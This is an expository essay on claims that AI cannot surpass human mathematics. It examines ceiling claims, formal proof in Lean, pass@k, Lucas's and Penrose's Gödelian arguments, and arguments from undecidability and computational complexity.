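# Claims that AI cannot outpace human mathematics, and the difficulty of comparing people with machines

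## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Philosophers, logicians and mathematicians have disagreed since the first electronic computers about whether some mathematics is beyond the ability of machines. Those who think so argue from theorems of logic, the theory of how much computing a problem needs, how present AI systems work, and ideas about what originality is. Writers who say "AI can't do real mathematics" may mean that no machine will ever match a human mathematician, or only that none has done so yet.

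AI systems now prove theorems that generations of experts failed to prove. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Much of the remaining dispute is about whether machines can also invent the concepts and theories that make proofs interesting, and how to compare them fairly with people.

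### The four parts of a ceiling claim

A ceiling claim is a statement that some mathematical or computational achievement is beyond a stated class of machines. Testing one requires identifying four things: the achievement, the class of machines, the people the author compares them with, and the strength of "cannot". "Cannot" may mean in principle (no machine of that class could do it, however much time and memory it had), in practice (a machine could do it, but only with more time, memory or money than anyone will have), or not so far (no machine has done it yet).

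The claim "computers cannot do creative mathematics" is too vague to refute. One more specific reading is that no AI system has yet proved a conjecture that specialists had tried and failed to prove, which the results of 2026 refute. The table starts with this reading and changes one part at a time.

| Part changed | The claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| None | No AI system has so far proved a conjecture that specialists tried and failed to prove | One such proof, dated before the claim |
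| Achievement | No AI system has so far introduced a concept around which mathematicians built a new theory | One such concept; a proof of a famous conjecture is not enough |
| Machines | No language model working without other software has so far proved a conjecture that specialists tried and failed to prove | One such proof from a model alone; a proof that needed other software leaves the claim standing |
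| People | No AI system has so far proved a conjecture that first-year graduate students tried and failed to prove | One such proof, which could be far easier |
| Strength | No AI system could ever prove a conjecture that specialists tried and failed to prove | One such proof at any date; until it comes, no number of failures establishes the claim |

Failures cannot establish that something is impossible in principle, so anyone who claims this needs an argument. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that artificial general intelligence is impossible, not just distant, because producing it would require a model of systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. Benchmark scores do not directly test that reasoning, though a machine with general intelligence would refute its conclusion. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, made a much weaker claim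 about computers in Quanta Magazine's *How Close Are Computers to Automating Mathematical Reasoning?*, saying that "they have never solved a hard problem on their own". He was describing the record up to 2020, so later proofs make his remark out of date but do not show that he was wrong at the time.

"Human level" can mean the level of a student, a specialist, or a whole profession working for a century, so researchers measure a specified group of people on the same tasks as the AI and call the result a human baseline. In August 2026 the essay *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* judged AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", but predicted that they would acquire the kind of creativity they lacked, probably sooner rather than later. By the autumn Runge (2026) was writing in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* that AI had become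 better than even the best mathematicians at proving and validating results. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, more cautiously called AI "remarkably good at proving theorems". The first two verdicts differ partly because of what happened in the weeks between them, and partly because the August essay gives most weight to building new theories while Runge is writing about proof.

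Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, openly makes the same shift from one achievement to another. He accepts that many of the new AI results are correct, but argues that they do not establish a capacity to invent concepts and theories, which he regards as the creative core of mathematics. This is a valid ceiling claim, but it needs its own test, fixed in advance, or its defenders will narrow it each time a machine succeeds. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, partly supply such a test. Their ten criteria for automated discovery require, among other things, that a system propose new theorems and definitions, pick out a few as interesting, give reasons for the choice, and keep making discoveries when its earlier ones are added to its stock of knowledge.

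The widest definition of "machine" in common use comes from Alan Turing. His thesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* sets out, is that the idealized computers now named after him can do anything "purely mechanical", so a limit on Turing machines is a limit on every ordinary computer, present or future. Other limits apply to much narrower classes. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) derives its limit only for systems that never make a false claim and whose users assume they never do. People can solve some problems that such a system cannot. The theorem doesn't cover any current language model, because they all sometimes make mistakes.

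### Two senses of "outpace"

Outpacing human mathematics could mean reaching results that people cannot reach, or reaching results sooner or more cheaply than people would have. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) refers to speed when it describes a rival that produces knowledge "at volumes and speeds" no human team could match. Dates and costs are evidence for the second kind of claim, but they may support different conclusions. According to Klainerman, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort reportedly took as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars of computing, so it was early but expensive. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a report that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each.

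Reach is harder to define. Within a fixed formal system, as Klainerman notes, an algorithm can go through all possible proofs and will eventually find a proof of any statement that has one. An immortal person with endless paper could do the same. In principle, people and machines can therefore reach the same theorems within that system, and "results that people cannot reach" has a meaning only once someone sets a limit, such as a working lifetime or the longest argument a reader can take in. Under such limits, a large enough difference in speed becomes a difference in reach. The Riemann proof, for example, runs to 17 million lines of code, which would take about sixteen years to read at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day.

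Some ceiling claims do not deny outpacing in either sense. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, argue that settling open problems (precise mathematical questions with no known proof or refutation) will stay difficult for computers for essentially the same reason it is difficult for people, which is that the task is hard for any computational system. Their thesis would be consistent with a machine that settled conjectures a thousand times faster than the whole profession, so long as the machine could still fail to settle the next one.

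### Proof, formal proof and Lean

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that someone has put forward without a proof. A proof is a step-by-step logical argument that the statement is true, and mathematicians call a proved statement a theorem. Examples can't replace a proof, because someone could add a million pairs of odd numbers, get an even number each time, and still not know that the next pair would have an even sum. To prove that every pair does, write the two odd numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is even.

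Proofs in journals are written for experts and skip steps the author expects them to fill in. A formal proof includes every step, starting from a list of axioms and applying only fixed rules, such as the rule that B follows from A and "A implies B" together. Barkeshli and colleagues picture all provable mathematics as a network that grows out of the axioms by such steps. Finding a path through the network may take centuries, but checking one requires no insight and can be done by a program.

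Lean is a programming language and proof checker for formal proofs. Mathematicians favour it over its competitors largely because of its library, Mathlib. According to Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mathlib has more than two million lines and covers most of an undergraduate degree and a good part of graduate study. Every proof must pass a small program at the centre of Lean called the kernel. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that Lean's developers also advise exporting a proof and running it through several independent checkers, because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Breitner wrote one of these checkers, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

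Lean certifies the statement in the code, but a person still has to check that the code expresses the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. The theorem becomes false if someone states it in Lean for all "natural numbers", because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept the false version as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempt to prove it.

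The post recommends asking four questions: does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove that statement, and can we rule out that it exploits a fault in the checker? Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, the code for around 38 did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities answered yes to all four questions.

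Until recently, people wrote nearly all Lean code by hand, which was slow. Taylor says that a collaborator suggested in February 2026 that language models might be able to write Lean code, and that within a month two of their joint papers were in Lean.

### How a language model learns to write proofs

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths called weights. Developers train it in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes for lay readers. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in an immense amount of text, and a training program adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. That text includes the mathematical literature on the internet. A model at this stage can continue a proof in a plausible style, but the continuation may be wrong.

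Reinforcement learning comes next: the model produces answers, and the training program rewards the good ones and penalizes the bad. For tasks such as mathematics and coding, developers can use rewards that a program can verify, by comparing a final answer with the known one or passing a formal proof to Lean. Training then makes the kinds of working that led to success more likely. This matters for the arguments about originality because a correct argument earns the reward whether or not anyone has written one like it.

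Once a model is trained, how people run it affects what it can do. Current systems write a chain of thought, intermediate text that breaks a problem into steps and tries alternatives before answering. A longer chain uses more computing and often gets further. Developers also connect models to tools, such as a web browser, memory, a programming language or Lean, and let them work as agents through many rounds of planning and checking. Runge divides such a system into a brain (the trained model), maps (the papers and databases it can consult) and tools, all within a computing budget. A claim that the brain has a ceiling may not apply to the whole system.

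### Repeated attempts and pass@k

A machine can also try again, many times, at a cost that is easy to count. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Hence

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a model proves a statement in 2 percent of its attempts. With p = 0.02 and k = 100, pass@k is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.87. Thirty-five attempts give a better than even chance of at least one proof, and two hundred give a chance of about 0.98.

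The formula applies to one problem at a time, and putting an average success rate into it can be badly misleading. Suppose a model has a 4 percent chance of solving each problem in half of a test and no chance on the rest. Its average over single attempts is again 2 percent, but a hundred attempts at each problem will solve only about 49 percent of them, because repetition doesn't help where p is zero. Attempts that tend to fail for the same reason are also not independent, so repeating them helps less than the formula predicts. The correct attempt also has to be identified. Lean does this automatically for formal proofs, but if the output is ten pages of ordinary mathematical prose, an expert may have to read all hundred versions.

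Whether a model with p = 0.02 "can" prove the statement depends on what counts as the machine. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it on a given occasion). By that definition, a single run of the model lacks the capability, but a system that runs the model a hundred times and tests each attempt with a proof checker comes close to having it. Runge avoids this difficulty by defining the chance that a machine proves a given statement within a given budget. If each attempt uses the same amount of the budget, the budget fixes k, and pass@k is a special case of Runge's measure. A claim that AI cannot prove something "in practice" therefore also needs to specify a budget.

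### Four families of argument

The argument from logic starts with Gödel's incompleteness theorems. They imply that a consistent formal system leaves some true statements unprovable if it can express enough arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. Proponents infer that human mathematicians can recognize truths that no machine can prove. The argument from computability and complexity is that no program can settle every mathematical question, and that a search for proofs may take more time than any computer will have. A third argument is based on how language models compute. They produce text piece by piece, with a bounded amount of work for each piece, and proponents expect errors or a lack of computing depth to stop them in long arguments. The argument from originality, of which Klainerman gives a recent version, is that a system that learns from finished texts has no access to the thinking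 that produced them, so it can rework old ideas but cannot have new ones.

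## The argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems

The logician Kurt Gödel proved the two incompleteness theorems in 1931. The best-known proponents of the argument based on them are the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. Their ceiling claim is about what every possible computer cannot do in principle, so what AI systems have proved so far could not settle it. The claim depends on the theorems and on a further premise about what people know.

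### What the theorems state

A formal system F consists of a language and the axioms and rules that its proofs may use. Gödel's theorems apply if F contains enough arithmetic. The usual benchmark is Peano arithmetic (PA), a short list of axioms about adding and multiplying whole numbers, together with the principle of induction. F is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless because, in ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction.

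An existential statement (Σ1) is a statement that some number has a checkable property, so one example proves it. A universal statement (Π1) is a statement that every number has such a property. One counterexample refutes it, but no finite list of cases proves it. Peano arithmetic (PA) proves every true existential statement, since it can verify an example by calculation. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind proves every true universal statement.

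In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, Feferman states the theorems in essentially these terms: F is any system that contains PA, and G is a universal statement constructed from F.

- First theorem: if F is consistent, F does not prove G. If F is also 1-consistent, F does not prove the negation of G either.
- Second theorem: if F is consistent, F does not prove Con(F), the universal statement that expresses F's consistency.

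A system is 1-consistent if it never proves that some number has a checkable property while also proving, separately for each number, that it lacks the property. J. Barkley Rosser later found a different sentence for which consistency alone is enough to prove both halves of the first theorem.

To build G, Gödel turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He gave a number to every formula and to every finite series of formulas. The relation Proof(x, y) holds when y is the number of a proof in F of the formula with number x. This relation can be checked for any two numbers, and the language of arithmetic can express it. Con(F), for example, is the statement that no y satisfies Proof(c, y), where c is the number of "0 = 1".

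The next step makes a sentence refer to itself. Take a formula with a gap for a number, and let n be the formula's own number. Write n in the gap, and let d(n) be the number of the sentence that results. Now consider the formula "no y satisfies Proof(d(x), y)", where x marks the gap, and call its number m. Writing m in the gap gives

G: no y satisfies Proof(d(m), y).

But d(m) is defined as the number of the sentence we get by writing m in the gap of formula m, and that sentence is G. So G is true exactly when F has no proof of G.

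If F proved G, some number p would encode the proof, and F could confirm Proof(d(m), p) by calculation. F would then prove that G has a proof, which is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore has no proof of G, so G is true.

This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside F, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G, and no consistent F does that. A consistent F therefore cannot prove Con(F), which is the second theorem.

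### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded that no machine can be an adequate model of a mind. His argument has six steps.

1. A machine has a finite number of types of operation and of built-in assumptions, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. A machine that models the mind must be able to do arithmetic, since minds can, and it must be consistent.
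3. By the first theorem, F does not prove its Gödel sentence G, so the machine cannot produce G as true.
4. A mind looking at F from outside can see that G is true.
5. The mind can therefore do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model of it.
6. The same goes for any other machine that anyone proposes.

Lucas compares this to a game. The mechanist, who believes the mind is a machine, moves first by specifying one, and Lucas replies with its Gödel sentence. If the mechanist adds that sentence to the machine as an axiom, the new machine has its own Gödel sentence, and Lucas replies with that.

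Step 1 holds for a program that never withdraws an assertion, because every such program corresponds to a formal system. Step 3 is Gödel's theorem. The problems are in steps 2 and 4, which both depend on consistency.

### Knowing that the machine is consistent

F proves "if F is consistent, then G", so the machine can follow Gödel's reasoning as far as the mathematician can. The mathematician can go further only by knowing that F is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that Lucas had confused two claims. The first, "I can see that if F is consistent, G is true", is correct, but the machine can prove the same conditional. Lucas needs the second, "if F is consistent, I can see that G is true", which does not follow from Gödel's theorem.

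In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect first read at a conference in 1990, Lucas (2003) replies that the mechanist has to vouch for the machine. He asks the mechanist whether the machine would affirm G. If the answer is yes, the machine is inconsistent and a poor model of a mind. If the answer is no, there is something the machine does not prove, so it is consistent and G is true. The logic is correct, but the decisive information comes from the mechanist. A machine given the same answer could also conclude G in one step. The mechanist may not know the answer, because no program can decide in general what a system proves.

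Consistency can be as hard to establish as any theorem. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of PA + R, where R is the Riemann hypothesis written as a universal statement. If R were false, PA would verify a counterexample, and PA + R would be inconsistent. So PA + R is consistent exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true, and in 2018 nobody knew whether it was. People know now, but they learned it from the proof that Alpöge produced with Claude, not by inspecting the axioms. Lucas could say that an idealized mind would have seen it anyway. But Koellner points out that a mind that could tell whether any given system is consistent would have an oracle for universal truths, which no machine has, so assuming such a mind at the start assumes the conclusion.

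Paul Benacerraf, who examined Lucas's argument in *God, the Devil, and Godel* (1967), raised the possibility that we are machines but cannot find out which ones. Lucas calls this vacuous because a mechanist who offers a black box without describing its program has given no reason to think there is a machine inside. This is a fair complaint about the evidence for mechanism, but it doesn't show that mechanism is false, because we could be machines even if nobody had described our program.

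Penrose tried to close this gap in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). His version of the argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose mathematicians decide what is true by following some algorithm A.
2. Mathematicians do not accept obscure rules on authority. They insist on reducing each step of a proof to something simple and obvious.
3. They could therefore see that A is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths.
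4. From A's soundness they could infer its Gödel sentence, which A cannot establish.
5. So mathematicians do not follow A, or any other algorithm.

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose first drew a more careful conclusion, that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" algorithm. He then argued that an unknowable one was not credible. He reasoned that if a formal system F consists of axioms and rules that we use, we must be able to see that each axiom is true and each rule valid.

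Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, asks what we should expect if some sound system F captured our reasoning. We would be able to prove "if F is consistent, then G", but not that F is consistent, and nothing in our experience contradicts this. F might be as complicated as a simulation of a whole brain, with no neat division into axioms and rules. A logician could convert it into an equivalent set of axioms and rules, but a single "rule" might then be as hard to understand as the original system. Penrose's second step is about the proofs mathematicians write down, which can be transparent even if the process that finds them is not. For example, nobody can read the weights of one of today's language models as a list of axioms, but Lean can check every line of a formal proof that the model writes.

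Penrose (1996) answered that he had never called an unknowable algorithm illogical, only far-fetched, because it would have to handle mathematics beyond the standard axioms of set theory, a skill that did nothing for our ancestors' survival. He thinks natural selection favoured a general, non-computational capacity to understand. This is a reasonable challenge to mechanists, but it is an argument about evolution. A general capacity to learn could have been useful to our ancestors even if it was computational, and Gödel's theorem does not rule that out.

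Feferman agreed with Penrose that a computational model of the mind was extremely implausible, but he thought the Gödelian argument did nothing to support that view. He also disputed Penrose's claim that people come to trust a system by grasping the objects it describes and seeing that its axioms are true of them. Logicians can also prove that a system is consistent if some more trustworthy system is. They have done this for systems strong enough for most everyday mathematics, without assuming that infinite sets exist independently of us. Penrose replied that such philosophical differences hardly matter if the argument concerns only universal statements. Perhaps so, but a relative consistency proof is ordinary mathematics, and a machine can find or check one.

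### Machines that make mistakes

Alan Turing gave a different answer before Lucas wrote. In a February 1947 lecture, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he added that people give wrong answers too, and that outwitting one machine is a "petty triumph" because nobody outwits all of them at once. Lucas replies to the second point that he doesn't need to beat all machines at once. A mechanist has to name one machine that equals the mind, and Lucas claims he can beat whichever one is named.

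The first point weakens the argument more. A machine can be programmed to answer "true" immediately when given a universal statement, then check 0, 1, 2 and so on, and change its answer to "false" if it finds a counterexample. Its final answer is correct for every universal statement, including the Gödel sentence of every consistent system. The machine proves nothing and never indicates that a "true" is final. But because it can retract answers, it gets every Gödel sentence right in the end, which no error-free program can do.

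Lucas considered machines that adopt unproved statements provisionally and drop them if they lead to a contradiction. He objected that these machines still follow definite rules, so a mind can construct a Gödel sentence for them too. The mind can do this, but the new sentence is about what the machine will accept in the end, which makes it more complicated than a universal statement. To see that the sentence is true, the mind would have to know that all the machine's final verdicts are correct, which is even harder to know than that the machine is consistent.

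People contradict themselves, and Putnam suggested that we might be inconsistent machines. Lucas argues that our contradictions are malfunctions, because we withdraw them when we notice them, whereas an inconsistent system would affirm anything. But he concedes that "the Gödelian argument can avail us nothing" against the possibility that a machine's inconsistency is too deep to come to light in a human lifetime. His remaining objection is that anyone who accepts this possibility has given up on reason.

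Penrose sets errors aside because mathematicians can correct them, and says he is concerned with what mathematical insight can achieve in principle. That idealization is legitimate if it applies to both people and machines. Once we correct the machine's errors as well, we again have to ask how anyone knows that the corrected system is consistent.

### A machine that adds its own consistency

A mechanist can also program the machine to make the mathematician's move. Start with PA and keep adding the consistency of the latest system as a new axiom:

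F₀ = PA
F₁ = F₀ + Con(F₀)
F₂ = F₁ + Con(F₁), and so on.

F₁ easily proves G₀, the Gödel sentence of F₀, because it has Con(F₀) as an axiom and PA proves "if F₀ is consistent, then G₀". F₂ proves the Gödel sentence of F₁ in the same way. A short program can generate every axiom in the series, and we can combine them into one system, F*.

F* proves that F₀ is consistent, that F₁ is consistent, and so on for each system separately, but it does not prove the single statement that they are all consistent. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so a contradiction in F* would already occur in some Fₙ. The statement that every Fₙ is consistent is therefore equivalent to the consistency of F*, which F* cannot prove. A mathematician who trusts the series can add the consistency of F* as a new axiom and continue, and so can a program.

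Lucas thinks the mind still has the advantage, because it only has to take the next step, whereas the mechanist must say in advance how the series continues past every such limit, and no program can name all the stages. Douglas Hofstadter objected that people might run out of names too. Lucas correctly answers that this assumes people have a machine's limitations, but his own argument assumes they don't. I. J. Good and Judson Webb object more sharply that if the method for defeating machines is definite enough to rely on, a machine can follow it. Lucas replies that people get "the hang" of the method in a way that no program fully captures, but this assumes what he set out to prove.

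Adding a consistency axiom is harmless for PA, but it can also make a consistent system inconsistent. Feferman shows this with a counterexample to a claim in Penrose's book. Let F be PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, so is F, because PA does not prove its own consistency. Now add Con(F), the axiom that F is consistent. Since F contains PA, the consistency of F implies the consistency of PA, which contradicts F's false axiom. Adding a consistency axiom takes one line of code, but a person or a machine needs some reason to trust the system first.

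### Penrose's revised argument

*Shadows of the Mind* contains a second argument, which does not require anyone to inspect F and see that it is sound. Penrose complained that only Chalmers, out of nine commentators in a symposium on the book, had addressed it. When Penrose restated the argument, he used "I am F" to mean that F captures every method of proof open to human mathematicians.

1. Suppose that I am F.
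2. Mathematicians trust their methods of proof, so F is sound. So is F′, the system we get by adding the assumption "I am F" to F.
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ does not prove it.
4. But I have just derived that sentence from the assumption that I am F, which is exactly what F′ should be able to do.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whatever F is.

Chalmers found no fault in the step from F to F′, but he rejected the premise that we know ourselves to be sound. He showed that this premise leads to a contradiction without any mention of machines. If a reasoner is certain that it never believes a contradiction, and can reason about its own beliefs, it can construct a sentence H that is equivalent to "I do not believe H". It can then argue: "If I believed H, I would believe that I believe it. I would also believe that I do not, since H is equivalent to that. I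 never believe a contradiction, so I do not believe H." But this conclusion is equivalent to H, so the reasoner now believes H and has contradicted itself.

Penrose responds by restricting the beliefs to universal statements. He imagines a being that asserts all the true ones and no others. It can safely trust itself, because H is not a universal statement for such a being. But the being is by construction not a computer. If the reasoner is a computer, "I never output H" is a universal statement and the contradiction returns. Penrose takes this as evidence that we are not computers, but a mechanist can equally conclude that we do not have unassailable knowledge of our own soundness.

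Logicians have since examined how the argument applies truth and provability to statements that themselves mention truth and provability. Without restrictions, this produces paradoxes such as "this sentence is false". Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, found that the premises are inconsistent if truth is unrestricted, and that the usual restrictions either break the reasoning or need assumptions a mechanist can reject. Koellner, in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), built a system called DTK that can handle such statements, and judged two of Penrose's steps illegitimate in it. Corradini and Galvan, in *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (2022), defended both steps under a narrower interpretation but did not find the argument fully conclusive.

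### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself claimed less. In a lecture on 26 December 1951, which according to Lucas (2003) was first printed in 1995, he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number solutions of equations that no humanly conceivable proof can settle, or both. Privately he believed that the mind surpasses machines and can settle every mathematical question, but he did not think he could prove it.

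Let K be everything an idealized human mind can prove, and assume that all of it is true. Suppose some machine F can prove exactly the statements in K. Then F is consistent, so its Gödel sentence G is true but F cannot prove it. The mind cannot prove G either, because it proves the same statements as F, and it cannot prove the negation of G, because the negation is false. G is therefore a truth that people can never settle. This conclusion can be avoided only if no machine proves exactly the statements in K.

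Koellner examines the argument in a formal system called EAT, which makes extremely generous assumptions about the mind. The idealized mind knows every truth of pure logic, including those with more symbols than the observable universe has particles. It knows everything that follows from what it knows, it knows only truths, and it knows that it knows them. William Reinhardt proved Gödel's disjunction within this system, so on these assumptions Gödel was right to call it a "mathematically established fact". Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson also worked out how EAT bears on three versions of mechanism.

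| Version of mechanism | Compatible with EAT? |
|---|---|
| Some machine proves exactly what the idealized mind can prove | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The idealized mind knows that some machine does so | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine of which the idealized mind knows this | No (Reinhardt) |

Lucas and the early Penrose had good grounds for rejecting the version in the last row, but they needed to refute the one in the first. No argument from EAT's assumptions alone can do that, because the first version is compatible with EAT. A mind could be a machine, and even know that it is one, as long as it did not know which machine it was. Anyone reviving the argument therefore has to add a premise about the mind that is stronger than EAT's, and justify it.

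### Why the argument would not protect open problems

Even if Lucas were right that for each machine there is a truth a mathematician could prove and the machine could not, that truth would be the machine's own Gödel sentence, which nobody was trying to prove and which a second machine with one more axiom proves easily. The theorems give no reason to expect a famous conjecture to be among the statements a particular machine cannot prove. If a conjecture has a proof from the standard axioms, a machine that works from those axioms can in principle find it. Feferman notes that most everyday mathematics needs only systems much weaker than set theory, so the proofs mathematicians usually look for are well within such a machine's range.

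The standard axioms leave a few questions undecided, including the continuum hypothesis, which says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Neither a person nor a machine can settle it using those axioms alone. Either could adopt a new axiom, but would then have to persuade other mathematicians to accept it.

The theorems also concern what a system could prove with unlimited steps, not how quickly it could find a proof, so they don't indicate who will settle an open problem first. Lucas conceded in 1961 that a machine might do better than a human mind "in nearly all respects", and he called the question it fails on "niggling". AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore no evidence against his thesis, and his thesis, even if true, gave no reason to expect that a human would prove the hypothesis first.

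## The argument from undecidability and computational complexity

The argument from undecidability and complexity holds that finding proofs is so hard, for people and machines alike, that no computer will make it easy. Because it treats people and machines the same way, it doesn't need a premise about what people can know, as the Gödelian argument does. The philosophers Dean and Naibo have recently defended it in detail. It starts from theorems about provability in general, and its weak point is the step from these to the particular conjectures that mathematicians want to settle.

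### No algorithm decides provability

In 1928 the logicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked whether an algorithm could determine which statements are logically valid, meaning that they follow without any premises. G. H. Hardy thought that if a set of rules could determine which formulas have proofs, "our activities as mathematicians would come to an end". In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no such algorithm exists.

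The usual proof starts from the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could always tell. We could then write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program halts when given its own text. If it does, G runs forever, and if it doesn't, G stops. Given its own text, G would halt exactly when it does not halt, which is impossible, so H cannot exist. A mechanical procedure can translate any program into a logical sentence that is valid exactly when the program halts, so an algorithm for deciding validity would solve the halting problem.

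The result also applies to ordinary mathematics, because a finite list of axioms is enough to formalize it. A statement T follows from the axioms A exactly when "A implies T" is valid, so an algorithm that decided provability in general would also decide validity.

A program can still search through all possible proofs, and it will eventually find a proof of T if one exists. If none exists, the search may run forever, and no general method can determine when to stop. Searching for a proof of T's negation at the same time would solve this problem in a complete theory, which proves or refutes every statement in its language. But by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leave some statements neither provable nor refutable.

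### A decidable theory that is still too hard

Some weaker theories are complete, such as Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. It can express "every number is y + y or y + y + 1 for some y", but not the twin prime conjecture or most other famous questions about numbers. Mojżesz Presburger gave an algorithm in 1930 that decides every sentence of the theory. When programmers tried it on early computers in the 1950s, they found it impractical even for very simple formulas.

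Fischer and Rabin (1974), in *Super-Exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic*, proved that no better algorithm could avoid the problem. Their theorem is about worst-case complexity, which is how the time or memory needed for the hardest inputs of a problem grows with input size. For some constant c > 0, any algorithm for the theory needs more than

2^(2^(cn)) steps

on at least one sentence of length n, once n is large enough. The same bound holds for the length of the shortest proofs, whatever axioms one chooses, as long as the axioms are complete and easy to recognize. A lucky guess does not help, because just writing the proof down would take too long.

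If c = 1, for example, a sentence of length 5 takes about 4.3 billion steps, or four seconds on a computer that does a billion steps per second. A sentence of length 6 takes 585 years on the same computer. A computer a billion times faster would finish length 6 in 18 seconds, but it would take about ten trillion years for length 7.

The proof uses the halting argument again, with a time limit. Deciding whether a program halts within 2^(2^n) steps on an input of length n takes roughly that many steps, because a faster decider would let us build a program that does the opposite of what the decider predicts. *Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic* (Rybalov, 2007) shows how to express this question as a short sentence about addition. To describe such a long computation, the sentence must express the multiplication of huge numbers in a language that has no multiplication.

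The solution is to define multiplication up to a limit. Let Mₙ(x, y, z) mean that x is less than 2^(2^n) and xy = z. M₀ only has to cover x = 0 and x = 1. Every number below the next limit has the form x₁x₂ + x₃ + x₄, where all four numbers are below the current limit. Since

xy = x₁(x₂y) + x₃y + x₄y,

we can define Mₙ₊₁ using Mₙ. If we simply copied the old formula for each multiplication, the length would multiply at every stage. But one copy is enough if we put "for all x, y and z, if they are one of these triples, then" in front of it. Each stage then adds a fixed number of symbols and squares the limit. After ten stages, x can have up to 309 digits. Similar methods produce a short sentence saying that some number encodes a complete run of the program that halts in time. A fast algorithm for addition would decide that sentence, and so answer the halting question faster than is possible.

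### Rabin's warning

Rabin applied these results to AI in *Theoretical impediments to artificial intelligence* (1974), an address to a computing congress in Stockholm. The year before, James Lighthill had blamed a "combinatorial explosion" for the disappointing record of theorem-proving programs in his report on British AI research. Rabin suggested that the explosion was inherent in the task. He predicted that any general theorem prover, even one for a very elementary part of mathematics, would be unable in practice to settle some fairly short sentences, and that this would happen "very often, perhaps even almost always".

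The theorem doesn't support "almost always", because it guarantees only one hard sentence of each large length. It also doesn't show how short the hard sentences are, because it proves that some positive c exists without giving its value. If c were 0.01, the bound for a sentence of 500 symbols would be 4.3 billion steps, and the 585-year sentence would have 600 symbols. Rabin's prediction about short sentences therefore also relied on experience with actual programs.

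He could also draw on results slightly older than the theorem about addition. Propositional logic only combines simple statements with "and", "or" and "not", so a truth table can decide any formula, but the number of rows doubles with each new variable. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin had shown that a fast way of telling whether some row makes a formula true would also give a fast way of solving every problem whose solutions are quick to check. These problems form the class NP, and most computer scientists expect that no such fast method exists.

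### Dean and Naibo's basic argument

Dean and Naibo update Rabin's argument. They write Prov(Γ) for the set of all statements provable from Γ, a list of axioms adequate for present-day mathematics. Their "basic argument" is as follows.

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and the complexity of deciding which statements belong to Prov(Γ) accurately measures how difficult it is.
2. For a wide range of relevant axioms, that complexity is high.
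3. If a problem has high complexity, no computer that we can build and use will be able to decide arbitrary cases of it.
4. AI will therefore not substantially reduce the difficulty of one of the central goals of mathematics.

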